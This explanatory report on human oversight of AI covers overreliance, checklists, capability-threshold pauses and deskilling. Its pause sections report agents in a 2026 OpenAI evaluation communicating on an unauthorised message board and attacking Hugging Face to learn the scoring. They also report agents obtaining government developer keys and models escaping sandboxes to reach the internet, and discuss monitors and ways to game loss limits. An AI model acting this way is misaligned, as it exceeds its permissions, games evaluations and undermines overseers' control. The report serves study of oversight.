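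These differences explain some of the conflicting results. In the meal experiment, people could see the food and often knew the answer, so making them look at it helped. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could also often recognise the right answer, but they had no reliable evidence that the AI had stopped working. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues received a signal about whether it had. The trials also measured success differently, so a design might reduce overreliance, as one did in 2021, and still fail a test of overall accuracy.

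Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, blame the mixed results on researchers who keep adding tools and measuring behaviour without a good theory of how people combine AI output with their own reasoning. The heart-sound trial supports their complaint. Anchoring theory predicts that people will do better if they answer before seeing the AI's answer, but it doesn't cover what happens when they then compare their answer with that of a supposedly better machine.

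### Motivation and time

People also need a reason to make the effort. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers studied how incentives and time pressure affect "cognitive surrender", their term for letting an AI do one's reasoning. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with help from an AI model, says that financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. If this second-hand account is accurate, motivation helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem by itself.

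Most workplaces offer no such payment, and many reward speed. A clerk with a queue to clear can enter the first option every time a screen asks for an answer before showing the AI's, and could answer email during a 30-second delay. Schlicker and colleagues let the physicians in their study replay each recording as often as they liked, and expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in ordinary practice.

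Designers call such deliberate obstacles friction, and how much of it people will tolerate depends on the setting. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* thinks that professionals in medicine or law may accept it, but that consumers usually abandon systems that require mental effort. Professionals whose employer selects the software may be unable to abandon it, but they can learn to get past the obstacle without thinking, as users of AI agents learn to click through approval prompts.

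As with approval prompts, an organisation can limit this problem by reserving friction for the most doubtful or consequential cases.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgeons have tried compulsory pauses on a much larger scale. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist stop three times to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

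*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* reported on the use of a checklist at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. Researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward. Major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009). Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist within a few years.

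From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 procedures in the months before the checklist was introduced with a similar number afterwards, across 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

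The checklist may still have had an effect. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients treated afterwards. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but they rule out a benefit close to the 2009 study's near-halving of deaths.

The earlier result may overstate the benefit. The study compared patients before and after the change but didn't include a group of hospitals that made no change, so other improvements could have contributed. The Ontario study had the same weakness, but it covered almost every hospital in the province, including those that weren't especially enthusiastic about the idea.

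The other explanation is that some Ontario teams filled in the checklist without really stopping. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the list. That nurse might have had to report a surgeon for skipping it, and the ministry published each hospital's score.

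The compliance figures also come from 2013, while the hospitals introduced their checklists between 2008 and 2010, so they are weak evidence of what teams were doing in the months when Urbach and colleagues counted deaths. Poor training is another possible cause, since studies that combined a checklist with team training had found larger benefits. But 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special measure, so any failure would have to be in the quality of the training.

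Results elsewhere have varied. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths across all acute hospitals in Scotland. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general rise in the quality of care is a less likely cause. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found benefits in some hospitals but not in others.

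### Pauses that exist only on paper

A completion rate measures whether somebody filled in the form, not whether a surgical team stopped to listen or a doctor examined an X-ray before typing "no fracture". An organisation that requires staff to pause before accepting AI advice could therefore report perfect compliance even if they carry on as before.

Answer-first software makes this easier to detect because it stores two answers for each case. If the correct answer later becomes known, a hospital can work out how accurate its doctors were before they saw the AI's answer. First answers no better than guesses suggest that people are clicking through. The hospital can also count how often doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Schlicker and colleagues used the first answers to show that physicians' unaided accuracy had held steady while their final accuracy fell.

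Written answers are harder to score, but a manager can read a sample. If staff give the same reason for accepting every recommendation, the question has become a formality. In an operating room, an observer can check whether people stop what they are doing during the pause and whether a junior team member ever raises a problem. Teams will behave better when observed, so a good result may not reflect their usual practice. If a team skips the pause in front of an observer, it very probably skips it at other times too.

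## Pausing development or release at a preset threshold

Some AI companies have promised to pause their work if a model becomes too dangerous. They name a capability in advance, such as helping amateurs make a biological weapon, and promise not to release a model that has it until they have suitable safeguards. Some also promise not to develop such a model further. A pause of this kind can last for weeks, and the company can lose its lead.

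### How a capability threshold works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes one way to test whether a model could help novices carry out a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift". The developer holds the model back if the uplift exceeds its threshold.

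Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate, and the company tests 50 novices with the model and 50 without it. If 40% succeed with the model and 30% without it, the estimated uplift is 10 points, but the margin of error is about 19 points, so the true figure could be as high as 29. The company would carry on if its rule were to stop only when a test shows danger, but it would have to wait or run a larger trial if its rule were to stop unless a test rules danger out.

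OpenAI took the more cautious approach in August 2026, when it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

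The companies do most of the measuring themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and at Google DeepMind it belongs to internal governance bodies. These people have the authority to pause development or release and have better information than anyone outside the company, but they have a lot to lose if a rival gets ahead.

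### What obliges the companies to stop

The three companies' frameworks differ in how firmly they commit the company to a pause:

| Framework | When the company has to stop | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may not release a model with a High capability, or go on developing one with a Critical capability, until safeguards are sufficient | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
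| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may not put a model that reaches a "critical capability level" on general release until an internal body accepts the case that it is safe | It has no equally firm rule for stopping training |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It undertakes to delay development if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic judges both conditions, and neither applies to a company that thinks it is behind |

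Anthropic's revision weakened its policy the most clearly. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if the most careful developer stopped and the others didn't. It had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before first having to meet it, so that the standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

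In return, Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the first one in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. The next report came out in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in the 186-page report were followed.

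That report also shows a weakness of thresholds that apply only to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the already announced Mythos 5. Keeping a model from customers does not stop staff from using it to build the next one. Google DeepMind partly addressed this in its 2025 revision by extending safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that can speed up AI research.

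OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its safeguards. The 2025 version of its framework introduced the exception for rivals' releases and stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI added stricter security and monitoring during training and promised a revision. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the old document dated from 2023.

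All these companies can rewrite their own thresholds. A law that only required them to follow their published frameworks would leave them that power.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. House Democrats later wrote that staff had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models in testing.

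OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. At least one concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part.

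The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But six days is short for this kind of work. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

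A limit on release could not have prevented the breach, because the agents were being tested inside the company. The breach also did not involve Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might be Critical.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work over the next three months. The dates and details come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later news reports.

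| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the breach | Running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other workloads one by one |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
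| From 7 August | Work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Many workloads were still on hold on 18 August, but the company had launched Astra by 11 September |
| 25 September | Training of its latest models | Training resumed by 23 October without internet access |

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model often runs code and uses tools during this stage, so a mistake can have effects outside the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

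During the August pause, OpenAI introduced a much smaller preset threshold. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

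*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident and said the new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours before the breach. That would have left ample time for the 30-minute check. But OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different one.

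### The second pause and how it ended

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and hours later it announced another pause. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) linked the pause to a separate incident that month, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

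The company said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". It didn't say which safeguards or who besides itself would have to be confident. Three days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that companies should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. That would reverse the usual arrangement, in which work continues unless a test gives a reason to stop. However, OpenAI called rigorous safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

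On 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, OpenAI announced that it had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that this covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that people would miss, but OpenAI designed them, ran them and decided when the results were good enough.

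Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, objected to that arrangement in a letter dated 29 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. According to Constantin, the letter also questioned the firing of three safety researchers and described training, testing and tool use as still paused. OpenAI had announced the resumption six days earlier, so the letter came too late to affect this pause.

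Only the restrictions on Astra followed from a capability threshold. OpenAI ordered the July and September stops at its own discretion, after something had gone wrong. The case shows that a company can halt expensive work for weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that a preset test will make a company stop before an incident.

### Looking for a better trigger

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measures. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability *p* to the word or word fragment that comes next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over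 a large body of text. A perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10.

Loss is a single number that researchers can calculate, so it is less vague than most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks.

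Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was less capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss this kind of progress.

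Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct continuations a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could do this less obviously by making the model give the right answer a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten for 1% of fragments. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 100,000, or about 0.115, and perplexity by 12%, though the model might be just as good at writing code. Auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model, to find out what it could do.

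Kaplan also worries that limits on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to train models to behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and according to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that a pause is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to measure. METR tried to assess this speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. A company under commercial pressure could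 easily choose the interpretation that lets it continue.

Larsen and colleagues still favour limits on loss as a start, if a reasonable third party administers them. They think others would notice blatant cheating and could improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause without using them. Progress could then jump if the limit were loosened or one company broke it, and others could steal the unused methods in the meantime. They would therefore limit work on such methods too.

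### Stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges have much more experience with preset pauses. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and each time trading resumed and the fall did not reach 13%.

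China introduced a stricter version on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator withdrew the system that evening. It said the halts were not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a limit locks them in. The second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, so traders who still wanted to sell after the 15-minute break had good reason to do so immediately.

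Share prices were also falling for other reasons, including worries about China's economy and currency, so we cannot tell from those two days how much the rule contributed. But the case suggests that people change their behaviour as they approach a known limit. An AI company that expected a pause might rush to finish a training run before the limit applied, release a model early, or train several models just below the threshold. The stock of unused training methods that Larsen and colleagues describe resembles the sell orders waiting for a market to reopen.

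A trading halt has advantages over a company threshold because it depends on a public number that no single trader reports, and it applies to everyone at once. It also ends at a fixed time, which suits a market because traders may need only a few minutes to take in the news. A fixed time would suit AI less well, since a dangerous model is no safer after two weeks unless somebody has improved the safeguards. An AI pause therefore needs a condition for ending, and outsiders who can check whether the company has met it.

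### If rivals continue

The most common objection to pausing, and Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise, is that a developer who stops alone may lose customers and influence to less careful competitors without making the world safer. President Trump made a similar argument about countries in September 2026. According to Condon, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers but later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

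The strength of the objection depends on which danger the pause is meant to prevent. If the fear is that somebody will eventually build a model that can cause a catastrophe, one company's pause may only change who builds it. But OpenAI paused partly to stop its own agents from breaking into other organisations' systems. Whether or not its rivals kept training, the pause prevented any attacks those agents would have made in those weeks.

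A short pause may also harm companies less than they fear, though this would not apply to a year-long pause. OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research, but it still launched Astra within about five weeks of restricting work on it. By 11 September, demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

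The usual proposal for longer pauses is coordination between companies. Suppose two companies would both rather pause together than race. If each would still prefer to continue while the other paused, a promise to pause will not hold without penalties. If each would willingly pause as long as the other did, they mainly need proof that the other has stopped. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rivals. These statements are consistent with the second, more hopeful case, but a company gives up little by supporting a pause that may never happen.

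Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose supplying the proof by having companies log all their computing work and auditors check how much of it went into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% while 51% of computing power serves customers, so companies could slow development and still earn money. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

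### Who checks the company

Outside evaluators can reduce the problem of companies judging themselves, but so far the companies have set the terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying the information could help other developers. METR published its overall conclusions about risk and disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had limited means of checking whether those conclusions were right. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics also faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access after the Hugging Face breach.

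Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says the evaluators will verify its safety practices and report incidents. That should make it harder to hide a crossed threshold, but it would not by itself give an evaluator the power to order or maintain a pause.

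Legislation could provide that power. A reader commenting on the investigators' report on LessWrong, an online forum, suggested requiring companies to accept outside investigations whenever an incident passes a preset level of severity, with access like that of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Governments have begun to use existing powers. Nolan reports that by early October 2026, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries can establish what went wrong and may lead to penalties, but they start after the harm. To act earlier, a regulator would need test results during a model's training and enough expertise to dispute the company's interpretation of them.

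## Keeping the skills that oversight depends on

A doctor, an outside evaluator or a regulator can dispute a system's output only if they know the work well enough to see what is wrong with it. People mostly gain and keep that knowledge by doing the work, so when a machine takes over a task, they get worse at noticing its mistakes, as Bainbridge warned.

A small decline in skill can make review harmful. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers, barely improves a system that is 95% accurate. If lack of practice reduces the share of errors she corrects to 30%, accuracy falls to 94.6%, which is lower than it would be without her review.

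Experienced workers can lose a skill, and people who start work after AI is introduced may never acquire it. To detect a loss, researchers have to measure the same people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. To study acquisition, they can compare beginners who learn with and without AI. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, while the experiments on programming mostly concern learning.

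### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. They still did some colonoscopies without it, so Budzyń and colleagues (2025) could compare doctors' unaided work in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

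Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly to blame. Zhou cites an experiment that suggests how this might happen. People watching recorded colonoscopies moved their eyes less when AI was marking the image.

But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. More of the later patients were men, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men have adenomas more often. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, or make clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected at random. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that AI-assisted procedures found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original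 28.4%. Doctors who had become less careful might do worse with AI too, but a change in the patients or the workload could equally have lowered both rates.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again:

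| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

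The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the months could have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with odds of finding a polyp from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the estimated odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

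A Japanese hospital used AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, though they might have done so anyway with three years of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That label seems right, given the two contrary results.

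### Programmers who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or the whole solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group was not significantly faster and scored lower on the quiz. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging, or working out why code fails, which is much of the work of supervising AI-written code. The median programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it, and those without AI had to find the causes themselves.

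Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
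| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show what anyone would have remembered a month later. It also cannot show what they would have learned in a job where they needed the library.

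In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code less.

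Both groups then had to add features without the agent, and those who had used it earlier still did slightly better. They did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, so the researchers concluded that a good starting point had made up for poor understanding. That is plausible, but the agent had helped produce the better starting point, so the adjusted comparison loses much of the protection that random assignment gives. The agent users' lower scores on the comprehension questions are firmer evidence of poor understanding.

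### Fractions and essays

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and the researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and the other group 74%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. When the researchers instead selected people by an unaided test beforehand, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

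People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The AI users had missed some practice and may have been less willing to try once the help was gone.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed study of writing with AI, measured electrical activity in the brain with scalp electrodes. The 54 participants wrote essays over several months using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, remembered their essays least well and felt the least ownership of them. In a final session with 18 people, those who gave up ChatGPT did not fully catch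 up with the group that had used no tools.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that study, calculated that it needed about 159 participants. They also found unclear statistics and a result that the paper described in opposite ways in two places. The study called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less active brains. The search-engine users quoted their essays as well as the participants without tools did, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory.

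Even if the memory result is sound, the study does not show that anyone became a worse writer, since people naturally find it harder to quote text they did not write. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning in small groups, while AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not show what they have learned.

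### What pilots forget

In the 1980s, Congress asked NASA to investigate how automation affected pilots. *Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026) reports that Earl Wiener concluded from crash reports that automation had caused some major accidents.

In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Fournel and colleagues report that pilots' minds wandered more as Casner increased the level of automation.

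Manual control skills can fade too. In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Someone who oversees an AI system needs to know what state the system is in and recognise when something has failed, but seldom needs manual skill. The pilots Casner studied had the most trouble with the first two abilities.

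### Ways to keep people in practice

The simplest remedy is to do some of the work without AI. The Japanese hospital in effect did this by leaving AI out of half its rooms, and its doctors kept their skills. But the Polish centres still did colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell there. Neither study assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work, so they don't show how much is enough.

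Working without AI can also harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a hospital that did one colonoscopy in five without AI would miss adenomas in about 1.6 more patients per 100 than if it always used AI. Telling people to work without AI may not be enough, either. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

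Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, mainly to protect their attention. Rotating them between oversight and doing the work themselves would also give them practice. The Norwegian trial tested this indirectly. Each doctor spent one period with AI and the next without it, and ended with about the same detection rate as at the start. But the trial had no group that used AI throughout, so it cannot show that the break preserved anyone's skill.

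Practice on a simulator puts no patient at risk and can include failures that people might not otherwise see for years. Hospitals could offer similar practice with recorded colonoscopies that contain known growths. The two studies of pilots help identify what people should practise, such as spotting a failed instrument, but they did not compare training schemes, so they don't show how often people need to practise.

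Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it. Fournel and colleagues describe prenatal ultrasound trainees who reached the required standard in fewer training cycles with help from an automated system. An AI tutor can also adjust its help as the learner progresses, as in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026). Or it can give people feedback on their own thinking, which *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports reduced how much they handed over to the AI.

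People may not choose such tools for themselves. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less. Making answers slightly harder to get might help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

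Casner proposed reversing the roles, so that the computer monitors the pilot and alerts them to mistakes. The pilot stays in practice because they still do the whole task. This resembles the designs in which a doctor records an answer before seeing the AI's, though the trials of those designs measured accuracy in single sessions, not whether skills lasted. Reversing the roles also saves little labour, and saving labour is often why an employer bought the system.

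None of this produces new experts if employers stop hiring beginners. AI can often do the simple tasks that beginners learn from, so a company may be tempted to keep only a few senior staff to check the AI's output. Each company can save money this way as long as others train the next generation, but they cannot all do it. To test directly whether keeping junior posts helps, researchers would have to follow employers for years, until today's beginners were senior enough to supervise.

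Keeping the posts also isn't enough if the people in them hand their work to AI. Employers can check for this by testing people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and linked them to the entrants in two supervised contests that prohibit it. Yao concludes that the results are consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute for practice. The study supports the idea that AI-assisted work alone is a poor guide to what someone can do, though it was not an experiment.

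### Which skills are worth keeping

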